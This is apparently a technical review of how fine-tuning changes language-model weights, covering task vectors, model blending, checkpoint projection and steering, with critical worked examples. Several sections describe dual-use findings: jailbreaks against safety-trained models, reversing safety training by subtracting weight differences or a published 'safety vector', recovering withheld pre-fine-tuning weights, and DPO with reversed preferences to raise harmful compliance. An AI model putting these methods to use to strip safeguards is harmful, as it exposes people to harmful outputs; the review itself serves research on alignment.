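If the effect of adding a weight difference is proportional to its coefficient, one measurement is enough to predict the effect at any other coefficient. Halving the coefficient halves the effect, and changing its sign reverses the effect. A successful search for the best coefficient is much weaker evidence of proportionality, because it needs only one value that works.

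In the two-weight model f = w1·w2, fine-tuning from (1, 1) to (2, 2) gives a task vector of (1, 1). Subtracting λ times this vector from the original weights gives f = (1 − λ)².

| Coefficient subtracted | Actual output | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |

Someone who wanted to eliminate the output and tested only scaling coefficients between 0 and 1 would choose 1 and report complete success, but subtracting twice as much would bring the whole output back.

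Tuning the coefficient that scales the summed weight differences can make a large difference, as Sommariva and colleagues found with eight image tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best for sums, though the best value varied a lot. If each task responded in proportion to its own weight difference and no task disturbed another, a coefficient of 1 would give every task its full benefit. A lower best value suggests that the tasks interfere with each other, that they respond nonlinearly, or both.

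One of their checks does bear on linearity. If outputs were linear in the weights, averaging two models' weights would give exactly the same outputs as averaging the models' outputs. For pairs of CLIP models, the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99, and averaging outputs was slightly more accurate. But models can have similar accuracy without having the same outputs, and later tests on CLIP by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues pointed to weight disentanglement rather than linearity.

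Accuracy and toxicity rates are also awkward measures of linearity, because they count how many answers cross a threshold. Suppose the score of the right answer rises steadily as λ grows. Accuracy on that question stays at zero until the right answer scores higher than every other answer, then jumps to one. These jumps can form a smooth curve when averaged over many questions. A test of whether outputs change in proportion to λ therefore has to record the scores themselves.

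### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

Another way to study the space between two models is to walk along the straight line from one to the other and look for a point where the model gets worse. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard definition. For models A and B with about the same loss, where L is the loss on some chosen data,

loss barrier = the highest value of L((1 − λ)A + λB) for λ from 0 to 1, minus ½(L(A) + L(B))

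If two models each have a loss of 2.0 and their worst blend has a loss of 2.6, the barrier between them is 0.6. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. The barrier formula requires the models to have similar losses, which matters when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. If their losses are 4 and 2, the formula gives a barrier of at least 1 even if the loss falls steadily from one model to the other. In that case it makes more sense to measure how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two values.

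A low barrier means that no blend is much worse than the two endpoints, but the loss could still stay flat for most of the way and then drop, and the model's answers could change suddenly. Kiss and colleagues found a mild example of uneven change in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks separately and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. Moving about a tenth of the way from one network to the other slightly raised accuracy, which then fell towards the midpoint. In one set of wide networks, the average gain was about 0.18 percentage points. Moves of the same length in random directions gave no such gain.

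### Blending fine-tuned language models

In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then blended their weights. The generated text became smoothly more positive as the positive model's share of the blend rose. After the prompt "The movie was", favourable words became steadily more probable and unfavourable ones less so. Extrapolating beyond the positive model's weights made the text even more positive, while perplexity and grammar stayed stable.

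They report no perplexity barrier between the two models. However, they used a larger model to measure the perplexity of the text that each blend wrote, and text can score well just by being commonplace. They also measured the loss on fixed reviews for 400 blends of the original, positive and negative models. It was considerably lower near the line through the two fine-tuned models than elsewhere.

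Another of their comparisons comes closer to testing linearity. They edited the original GPT-2 in two ways. One added α times the difference between the positive and negative models' weights to GPT-2's weights. The other added α times the difference between the two models' token scores to GPT-2's token scores. If scores were linear in the weights, the two edits would have the same effect. For α between 0 and 1, the curves for sentiment and perplexity almost coincided. This is good evidence of near-linear behaviour in that experiment, although the fine-tuning was gentle, with 1,000 steps at the lowest learning rate the researchers had tried.

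Blending failed when the models didn't share a starting point. Rofin and colleagues blended DistilGPT-2, a small language model, with a model of the same architecture that they had pre-trained from scratch on different text. The blends lost basic language ability, which the researchers attribute to the much larger distance between the two sets of weights. Neuron order may also matter, since separately trained networks can perform similar computations with their neurons in different orders, and averaging mismatched neurons disrupts the function of both.

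More recent work blends chat models, which answer directly, with reasoning models, which first write out a long chain of thought. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, tested blends of two such pairs on five mathematics benchmarks. One pair is the "instruct" and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-4B. The other is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. In the table, λ is the reasoning model's share of the blend.

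| λ | Qwen3-4B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: answers with long reasoning (%) | 7B pair: accuracy (%) | 7B pair: answers with long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 0 | 34.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 64 | 57.6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 100 | 66.2 | 79 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 | 67.3 | 100 |

Average accuracy rises fairly smoothly, though the Qwen3 blend at 0.7 is more accurate than both of the models it came from. The style of the answers changes more abruptly. In the Qwen3 pair, no answers used long reasoning at 0.3, and all of them did at 0.7.

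The share of the fine-tuning effect that a given fraction of the weight difference produces also depends on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the first 30 per cent of the weight difference gave the 7B model 88 per cent of its total gain. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it gave only 14 per cent, and accuracy then dipped at 50 per cent of the weight difference before rising again. The dip was one problem in thirty, so it may be noise, but the difference between the two benchmarks is too large to be explained that way.

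Yang and colleagues infer linear mode connectivity from the cosine similarity of the models' weights, which is above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence because the weights that two related models share dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (100, 0) and (100, 10) have a cosine of 0.995, however much the second entry affects the output. The accuracy of the blends is better evidence that the path between the models is usable.

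### Lines between safety-trained models

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, applied these methods to safety training, mostly using a small transformer and an artificial language. Each prompt gave the model an operation to apply to a string of symbols, and the researchers marked some combinations of the two as unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe prompts with a "null" token, which stood in for a refusal. The researchers compared supervised training, DPO and a form of unlearning that rewards the null token and penalises the unsafe answer.

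The models trained by the three methods were linearly connected. Along the line from the supervised model to the unlearned one, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around the safety training) succeeded gradually less often, and performance on safe prompts held up. The three methods had therefore led to the same low-loss region, though they may have moved the weights in different directions to reach it.

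The researchers also scaled each method's weight difference by coefficients from 0 to 1.5. In this small model, going beyond 1 made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks and barely affected its performance on safe prompts. DPO and unlearning didn't show this improvement, although the DPO model had plenty of room to improve. One type of jailbreak succeeded against a version of it 97 per cent of the time.

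The evidence is more limited for a real language model. Jain and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2 7B from the base version to the chat version and beyond, and found that the activations for safe and unsafe prompts grew steadily further apart. They didn't report how often the blended models refused. The weight difference also came from both safety training and training to follow instructions, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of safety training.

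Changing the coefficient on a weight difference can undo fine-tuning as well as apply it. Lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0 turns a safety-trained model back into the model from before that training, but anyone who can do this already has the earlier model.

### Merging to restore safety

Developers can also weaken a chat model's safety training by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data often makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to repair this by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the chat model's. The merged weights are (1 − λ) times the chat model's weights plus λ times the fine-tuned model's weights. This is equivalent to subtracting a fraction 1 − λ of the weight difference from the fine-tuned model.

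They fine-tuned chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with LoRA on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and software tool use, and chose λ by validation performance. They used a classifier to assess the models' answers to plainly harmful instructions. Fine-tuning made every model answer more of these instructions. Merging often brought the rate close to that of the original chat model while maintaining or improving performance on the new task. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, helped only a little. In Llama-3-8B, merging also restored most of the general ability to follow instructions that fine-tuning had damaged.

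If the new skill and the loss of safety were both proportional to λ, undoing half of the safety loss would also remove half of the new skill. The success of merging is evidence that at least one of them changes nonlinearly with λ, so that safety returns before much of the skill is lost. Part of this nonlinearity may come from the measures, since accuracy and refusal both depend on thresholds.

Farn and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, used only harmless training data and didn't try jailbreaks. It is therefore unclear how well merging would repair a model that someone had deliberately trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

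Some other teams make a "safety vector" instead. As Farn and colleagues describe it, they train a chat model on harmful data, then subtract the harmful model's weights from the original chat model's. Adding this vector to another fine-tuned version of the chat model can restore some of its safety. Subtracting it from the original chat model gives the harmful model by definition, so an attacker can also use a published safety vector.

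### Contrastive weight steering

A single task vector contains everything the model learned from the training data, including its format, topics and tone. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger developed, aims to isolate one behaviour by training two models in opposite directions. They have a model answer simple questions under an instruction to display some trait, such as flattery, and again under an instruction to display its opposite. They then remove the instructions from the data and use LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. The steering direction is the difference between the two:

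w = θ₊ − θ₋

Because both copies start from the same weights, w also equals the first task vector minus the second. Suppose the first task vector is (3, 4) and the second is (−3, 4), where the 4 in each reflects the style that both datasets share. Subtraction removes the shared part and leaves (6, 0). Rofin and colleagues had used the same formula on film reviews. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues use differences between models trained on contrasting styles to adjust how strongly a model writes in one of them.

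Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with activation steering, which uses steering vectors. They built both from the same kind of narrow data. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, activation steering had little effect on questions unlike those used to build the vector. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the substance of the answer as well as its tone. When they steered models towards "evil" behaviour, weight steering carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. Activation steering also produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning the model had just written.

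Another of their experiments tested whether steering could restore refusals. They trained a model on school mathematics problems that it never refused, then tested it on harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. They built the steering direction from only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. Weight steering made the model refuse the disguised questions too, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Including refusal examples in the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who still controls the training may not need steering.

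The two kinds of steering can differ because of how a network's blocks are structured. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block that adds its result, F(x), to its input, x, and passes on x + F(x). Fine-tuning the block's weights changes only F(x), whereas steering after the block acts on the sum and can't treat the two parts separately. On real datasets, using both methods together did better than either could alone.

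However, the comparison may not hold for every form of steering, because Fierro and Roger used one main method of activation steering, although they also tried applying it at every layer. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues note that weight and activation methods are hard to compare because researchers often study them separately, and they propose treating both as changes to the weights. Fierro and Roger also checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to longer answers or other skills. They suggest that weight steering works because small weight changes have roughly linear effects, but subtraction can remove what two datasets share even if the remaining direction has a nonlinear effect.

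### Recovering unpublished weights

All of these methods require the original weights or several related models. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered original weights with high precision from several LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, including versions of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Withholding the original weights is therefore not always enough to protect them. In this setting, fine-tuning can be reversed almost exactly in the weights without assuming that outputs respond linearly to them, but the result doesn't apply when a developer releases a single, fully fine-tuned model.

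## Measurements of weights during training

Blending experiments test points on the straight line between two models' weights, but training may have taken a different path. Researchers can examine that path by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has attracted the most attention, because the weights change so steadily during it that two groups could predict useful later checkpoints from earlier ones.

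### A straight line fitted to every weight

Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from RLVR runs and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. They measured the fit with R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 when the weight changes at a constant rate. In their main run, which trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, the R² values clustered near 0.8, and over 70 per cent of the weights had an R² above 0.7.

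The measurements covered 13 settings. Twelve were reinforcement learning runs, which used three algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The median R² in these runs was between 0.73 and 0.87. The thirteenth was a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run, with a median R² of 0.43 and only 26 per cent of weights above 0.7. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT run also used a different model, a different dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times the usual one for the reinforcement learning runs.

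The percentages exclude weights that never changed. This is reasonable, because a constant has no trend to measure, but it may leave out most of the model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only about a fifth of the weights.

The model's outputs also changed steadily. The researchers had the starting model write solutions to competition problems, then computed the log-probability of every token in those fixed texts at each checkpoint. The median R² for tokens lay between 0.73 and 0.84 in the reinforcement learning runs. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a change of course in the reasoning, became steadily more likely, while the probabilities of tokens in routine arithmetic barely changed.

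### What R² against time can and can't show

A high R² for the weights shows that they moved at a steady rate, but the outputs can still be nonlinear in the weights, as in the two-weight model.

If the weights and the token log-probabilities both change steadily over time, the change in log-probabilities must be roughly proportional to the distance the weights have moved along their path. This is evidence that outputs are nearly linear along one line through weight space, on a fixed set of texts. They may not be linear in other directions, including those along which someone might edit the weights to remove a single behaviour.

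R² can also be fairly high when the movement isn't steady at all. A random walk takes random steps with no preferred direction, yet regressing it on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series (Nelson and Kang, 1983, *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*). The table compares this value with the R² of some other patterns, calculated from the formula.

| How the weight moves during the run | R² against time |
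|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 1 |
| With the square root of time, covering half the distance in the first quarter | 0.96 |
| Not at all, except for one jump halfway through | 0.75 |
| Fast at first, covering 63 per cent of the remaining distance in each tenth of the run | 0.48 |
| At random, with no trend | about 0.44 on average |

A threshold of 0.7 is lenient because a weight that jumps once and otherwise stays still can pass it. Wang and colleagues compare against SFT and don't report a random-walk baseline. Their main finding holds against that baseline too, because all 12 reinforcement learning runs have medians far above 0.44. The weights do drift, but the strength of the drift should be judged relative to a random walk rather than to zero.

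The SFT result is harder to interpret because a median R² of 0.43 is about what a random walk would produce, but also close to what a weight would produce if it moved smoothly and then leveled off. If all the weights level off together, the path is straight and only the speed changes. So the low R² doesn't show that SFT follows a bent path.

### Why RLVR might move steadily

Wang and colleagues tested three possible causes and rejected them all.

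- Small updates: weights that changed by more than 5 per cent still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 32 per cent, but the median R² stayed at 0.84.
- The optimiser: AdamW, the usual choice, averages recent gradients, which could smooth the path. With plain gradient descent the median was still 0.81.
- Earlier SFT: a run that started directly from a base model had a median of 0.87.

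They attribute the steadiness to noise in the training signal. Their main algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so training penalises sound steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. They argue that these errors mostly cancel over many samples, leaving a slow drift towards patterns common in correct answers.

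Individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of the updates. Even such weak agreement can produce a trend over many steps. Suppose every step has length 1 and moves 0.03 along a fixed direction, with the rest in a new random direction each time. The steady part grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random part in proportion to the square root of that number, so both reach a length of about 33 after about 1,100 steps.

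Wang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about the average GRPO gradient, g. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, σ = √(p(1 − p)), and δ the weight change so far. For each correct answer, take the gradient of its log-probability at the starting weights, and call the average of these gradients v. Then

‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖/σ + 2CL‖δ‖²/σ

K describes how much the gradients vary among correct answers, κ limits how fast the gradients change as the weights move, L is the length of the longest correct answer, and C depends on curvature. When δ is zero, the right side is zero and g points exactly along v. This is because GRPO multiplies the gradient of each answer by (1 − p)/σ if it is correct and −p/σ if it is wrong. The gradients of all possible answers average to zero when weighted by probability, because making some answers more likely makes others less likely,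 so only the average over correct answers remains. The theorem limits how far the gradient can turn away from v during training.

The proof assumes the lazy regime, so it isn't evidence that RLVR stays there, and it leaves κ and the other constants unmeasured. It also doesn't establish that noise is the cause, because it concerns the average gradient, where sampling noise has averaged out, and because more variation among correct answers makes the bound looser. The speed also depends on the factor p/σ, which rises from 0.5 when the model solves 20 per cent of problems to 2 when it solves 80 per cent, so movement in a fixed direction could still become four times as fast.

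A more direct test added noise to SFT. Flipping the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, and a similar change to whole sequences raised it to 0.57. Adding still more noise lowered R² again. Noise can therefore make the weights move more steadily, but R² in these runs remained well below that of the RLVR runs. The flips also slowed learning, because flipping a share q of the signs multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2q. Flipping a quarter of them, for example, halves it. Slower learning gives the weights less time to level off, which by itself raises R².

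Wang and colleagues leave open whether weights follow equally steady paths during RLHF. They found that the weights stopped moving linearly near entropy collapse, a failure in which a model's answers lose almost all their variety.

### Predicting later checkpoints

If a path is straight, two checkpoints are enough to predict a third. Wang and colleagues estimated the weights at a later step t′ from those at steps t₀ and t₁:

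W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

Projecting the weights from the starting model and step 300 to about step 900 gave the best accuracy on AIME 2024, and projecting further lowered it. Applying the same formula to the model's token scores worked better than projecting the weights. It averaged 46.7 per cent over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, against 44.8 per cent for ordinary training. The paper suggests that the projection continues the early improvement while avoiding the damage from late training.

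To go further in weight space, they alternated real training with projection. One schedule repeatedly trained for 20 steps and then projected the change forward by 100 steps. It reached 38 per cent on AIME 2024 after 180 real training steps, 6.1 times fewer than the 1,100 in the ordinary run. The speedup was only 1.6 times at 40 per cent accuracy, which took 900 real steps on a schedule that alternated 100 real and 100 projected steps.

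These numbers give a rough estimate of how much a projected step is worth. In the faster case, nine cycles contain 180 real and 900 projected steps. The total of 1,080 is close to the 1,100 steps of ordinary training, so each projected step was worth about as much as a real one. At the 40 per cent level, about 900 real and 900 projected steps replaced about 1,440 ordinary steps, so each projected step was worth about 0.6 of a real one.

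No correction would be needed if the path were perfectly straight and its direction were known exactly. Wang and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the correction is that a direction estimated from a few checkpoints contains errors, which grow with the length of the projection. Another possible explanation is that the path bends. Either problem would affect someone who tried to undo a whole training run using a direction estimated from only part of it.

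### One direction for each weight matrix

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. For each weight matrix, they wrote the change at each step as a vector and computed the single direction that best fits all these vectors. They could then describe the matrix's movement with one number per step, its distance along that direction. Checkpoints rebuilt from these numbers kept nearly all of the accuracy gain, and the numbers grew almost linearly, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

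Wei and colleagues call this a rank-1 trajectory. The term describes how a matrix moves over time and doesn't mean that the change in the matrix has rank 1.

Random walks are again a useful baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions has about 60 per cent of its variance along one direction, and that its position along that direction traces half a cosine wave over time. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.99.

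Wei and colleagues measure change from the starting weights instead of from the average position, which changes the results expected from a random walk. The leading direction of a random walk would then account for about 84 per cent of the variation in the top five directions, with an R² of about 0.96. Wei and colleagues report 81 per cent for one representative matrix. By these two measures, an RLVR run is hard to distinguish from a random walk.

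The accuracy of the predicted models is better evidence that the leading direction contains a real drift useful for the task. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a projection from the first 75 steps raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 67.8 per cent at step 100 to 71.6 at step 500, matching the 71.5 of real training. A random walk has no trend to project, and Ilharco and colleagues found that adding a random vector did not change toxicity or fluency. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein likewise found that an image classifier's path during training resembled a random walk with a strong drift.

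Keeping only the leading direction also worked slightly better than projecting the raw weights, which reached 70.7 per cent at step 500. Wei and colleagues think the other directions contain mostly noise, which projection amplifies. But their accuracy figures on MATH show that the method becomes unreliable over longer distances.

| Model | Before training (%) | Real training, step 500 (%) | From first 50 steps: step 500 / 1,000 (%) | From first 125 steps: step 500 / 1,000 (%) |
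|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 / 66.3 | 70.9 / 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 / 78.3 | 83.7 / 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 84.7 / 22.7 | 87.5 / 85.6 |

The abstract gives projection from step 50 to step 1,000 as an example of continued improvement, but all three models got worse between steps 500 and 1,000. Two of the projections in the table scored below the untrained model.

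The Qwen3-4B results also offer evidence about why projections need correction. A longer observation period made the projection worse, when it should have helped if imprecision were the only problem. This suggests that the direction changed during the first 125 steps. However, real training had levelled off by step 500, so a projection to step 1,000 may fail simply because it goes too far.

### Low rank by design and low rank from training

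Cai and colleagues found that the leading singular direction of each weight matrix's change during reinforcement learning accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. This is compatible with the full-rank updates reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, because rank counts even very small singular values.

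The available measurements for DPO come from LoRA adapters, the pairs of thin matrices that store a weight change. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained rank-8 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Their stable rank could not exceed 8, whatever the training data, so a low value would be little evidence about DPO.

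Basu (2026), in *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, set a much higher rank limit of 128. After 800 steps of DPO on human preference data, the adapters had an average stable rank of about 3.6 in models ranging from 70 million to 1 billion weights. Training concentrated its changes in a few directions, although the limit allowed far more. This is better evidence of low rank that the designer didn't impose, but storing the change as a product of two matrices may itself favour a few directions. Settling this would require running DPO on the full weights, without adapters.

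Preference training doesn't seem to be the reason for the low stable rank. Basu found a similar stable rank after training adapters to predict the preferred answers as ordinary text, and the leading directions of the two kinds of adapter overlapped three to five times as much as expected by chance. In a pilot test by Paul, the stable rank of DPO adapters was within 4 per cent of that of SFT adapters after 600 steps. Basu's runs were short, and the loss was still falling at step 800. Without intermediate checkpoints, it is impossible to tell whether the stable rank had settled.

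Even when a weight change has low stable rank, its effect on behaviour may not be proportional to its length. Paul used DPO with reversed preferences to make the model favour harmful answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose with the number of training steps but levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, while the length of the weight change kept growing.

### When the path bends

The weights can follow a curved path during training even if the model's outputs are exactly linear in them. Suppose a model outputs w1 on prompt A and w2 on prompt B. Both weights start at 0 and should reach 1, but prompt A is ten times as common in the training data. If each step closes half of w1's remaining gap, it closes a twentieth of w2's. After three steps the weights are (0.88, 0.14), so the path first runs mainly along w1 and then turns towards w2.

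Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove a general version of this. When the loss is quadratic, each gradient equals the previous one multiplied by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of curvatures. The gradient's direction stays fixed only if it lies along an axis of curvature. RLVR runs may look straight partly because they are too short or too noisy to reach the point where the path curves.

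The forgetting and recovery experiments described earlier used a small transformer trained to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. They tested whether each skill has its own fixed set of directions by finding the main directions of the forgotten task's gradients and restricting recovery to those directions.

Accuracy recovered to 30 per cent without restrictions, to 10 per cent within the directions measured just after the forgetting, and to 7 per cent within those measured before it. These results fit the drift in the main directions noted earlier. That drift was large but not complete, since the overlap after 100 steps was still thousands of times the value for random directions.

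Weight measurements were similar for LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and a smaller version of it. The directions measured after forgetting contained about 15 per cent of the recovery move, and those measured before forgetting contained under 2 per cent. The first ten of the 50 recovery steps spanned 77 per cent of the move, compared with the 20 per cent expected if all the steps had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions. Recovery therefore had a strong early direction, but this direction is available only once recovery has begun.

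In an appendix experiment that complicates this account, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko forced LoRA recovery to stay within each set of directions for 50 steps. Recovery within the fixed set measured after forgetting gained 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for unrestricted recovery. Recovery within the directions spanned by the first ten recovery steps gained only 1.2, although those directions contain most of the unrestricted move. They regard the procedure as artificial and draw no geometric conclusions from it. Even so, it shows that a skill can return without most of the weight change that ordinary training would make. Behavioural reversal may therefore be possible within a small, fixed set of directions even when weight reversal isn't.

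### From a weight step to an activation shift

In their single-step test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used a learning rate of 0.0001 and found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the activation shift and a steering vector in layers 19 and 20. At ten times that learning rate, the two no longer matched. Adding the shift to the original model's activations raised accuracy on new statements by up to 10 percentage points, about as much as adding the steering vector did.

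Paul compared the leading output directions of the weight changes inside the attention layers with the directions that best separated two kinds of adapter in the model's hidden activations. He found almost no alignment, with a highest cosine similarity of about 0.098. Low similarity is expected, because later computation transforms the weight-change directions before they affect those activations. His result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, who ran the changed model and measured the resulting shift directly. Their method is the better test of the first-order formula.

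The test covered one small model, one task and one step, and experiments on larger models only partly confirmed other parts of the account. In a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the gradients had a clearly lower rank than random vectors put through the same procedure. In the 7-billion-weight version, the two ranks were almost identical, so the apparent low rank may come from using too few samples.

They also built steering vectors from random weight changes that had happened to improve performance on a task. These beat random steering in 9 of 14 combinations of model and task. In OLMo-7B, a gain of 1.2 percentage points on one task came with an average loss of 17 points on the others.

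## How preference training shifts activations across prompts

A single training step on a small Qwen model moved its activations roughly in the direction of a steering vector. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that a whole run of DPO adds nearly the same vector to the activations on every prompt, and that subtracting this vector nearly undoes the training.

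### The case for a single vector

Their argument starts at the model's last layer. To score a possible next token y, the model multiplies its final activations, h, by a vector e_y that belongs to that token, called its output embedding. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

log π(y) = h · e_y − log Σ exp(h · e_y′)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every y. It cancels when we compare a preferred token w with a rejected token l:

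log π(w) − log π(l) = h · v, where v = e_w − e_l

For this comparison, the DPO loss is −log σ(β(h · v − r)), where r is the same gap in the reference model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −β(1 − σ)v, so the loss falls fastest when h moves along v. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes the activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt.

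To test this, they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public datasets of human preferences between chat answers, keeping the embeddings fixed. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the last layer's activations before DPO from those after it, then averaged these shifts into a single vector. The cosine similarity between each prompt's shift and the average is in the high 0.9s according to the text, but peaks between 0.92 and 0.96 according to the histogram's caption.

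Subtracting a vector, scaled by a coefficient λ, from the DPO model's last-layer activations moved its alignment and safety scores back towards those of the base model. The scores moved steadily as λ rose and nearly matched the base model's at λ ≈ 1. In a matrix with one activation shift per prompt, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

### What the algebra leaves open

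The identity applies to two possible next tokens after the same text, but preferred and rejected answers are usually many tokens long. *MetaSteer* points out that the identity is exact only at the first position where the two answers differ. After that position, the preceding text differs between the answers, so the model's activations also differ and the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel.

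The direction v also changes with the pair of tokens. If all output embeddings had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, two pairs with the same preferred token but different rejected tokens would give vectors with a cosine of 0.5, and two pairs with no token in common would give a cosine of 0. Real embeddings are not perpendicular, but a measured cosine of 0.95 would still need an explanation beyond the algebra, such as a shared style in the preferred answers.

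The shift can also differ in direction from the slope because training changes the weights and so moves the activations h only indirectly. If J(x) is the matrix of slopes from the first-order expansion, a small training step on prompt x′ shifts the activations on another prompt x by a multiple of J(x)J(x′)ᵀv′, where v′ is the vector for the training pair. This shift points along v′ only if J(x)J(x′)ᵀ leaves the direction of v′ unchanged.

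The same argument would apply to SFT. The SFT loss for a target token y is −log π(y), and it falls fastest when h moves along e_y − ē, where ē is the average output embedding weighted by the model's current probabilities. This direction is also a difference between embeddings. If a gradient of this form were enough to show that training adds one steering vector, it would show the same for SFT on any dataset.

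Raina and colleagues also calculated the DPO gradient at a grid of points around one activation vector and found that the gradients were nearly parallel. This follows from the formula, which gives a multiple of v at every point when the token pair stays the same.

### What a cosine of 0.95 leaves out

The case for a shared shift depends on the measured cosines. If a shift has a cosine of c with the average shift, a fraction c² of its squared length lies along the average and the remaining 1 − c² is specific to the prompt.

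| Cosine with the average | Share of squared shift specific to the prompt (%) | Length of that part, in a shift of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 0.92 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.96 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.4 |

When a prompt's activation shift has a cosine of 0.95 with the average shift, the shared part dominates, but the rest is almost a third as long as the whole shift, and behaviour may depend on it. Suppose DPO shifts the activations by (9.5, 3.1) on harmful requests and by (9.5, −3.1) on harmless ones. The average over equal numbers of each is (9.5, 0), and both shifts have a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the first entry controls politeness and the second controls refusal, subtracting the average from the activations removes all of the new politeness and none of the change in refusals.

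A matrix of shifts can have one large singular value and still contain a similar prompt-specific remainder. The average shift has not been subtracted from the matrix, so the first singular value mostly repeats what the cosines already show. A ratio below 0.1 between the second singular value and the first also does not limit the sum of the others. If the first value is 1 and a hundred others are each just under 0.1, those hundred directions together account for nearly as much of the squared shift as the first. With a cosine of 0.95, the prompt-specific tenth of the squared shift could be spread over about eleven directions and still satisfy the ratio.

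Fine-tuning can greatly change what activations represent while leaving their cosine similarity to the originals close to 1. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after SFT on four separate tasks and found that their cosine similarity stayed above 0.96. It then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Measured in features, the similarity fell steeply as training went on. These cosines compare whole activations rather than shifts, so they don't measure whether the shifts agree across prompts.

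### Subtraction at the last layer

The near-return to base behaviour follows largely from the cosines, so it adds little as a separate, causal confirmation. After the last layer, the base and DPO models only convert their activations into token scores, using the same embeddings, so any edit that restores the base model's final activations must restore its outputs. If every shift has length 10 and a cosine of 0.95 with the average shift, the average has length 9.5, and subtracting it leaves a gap of length 3.1. That removes 90 per cent of the squared difference between the two models' activations.

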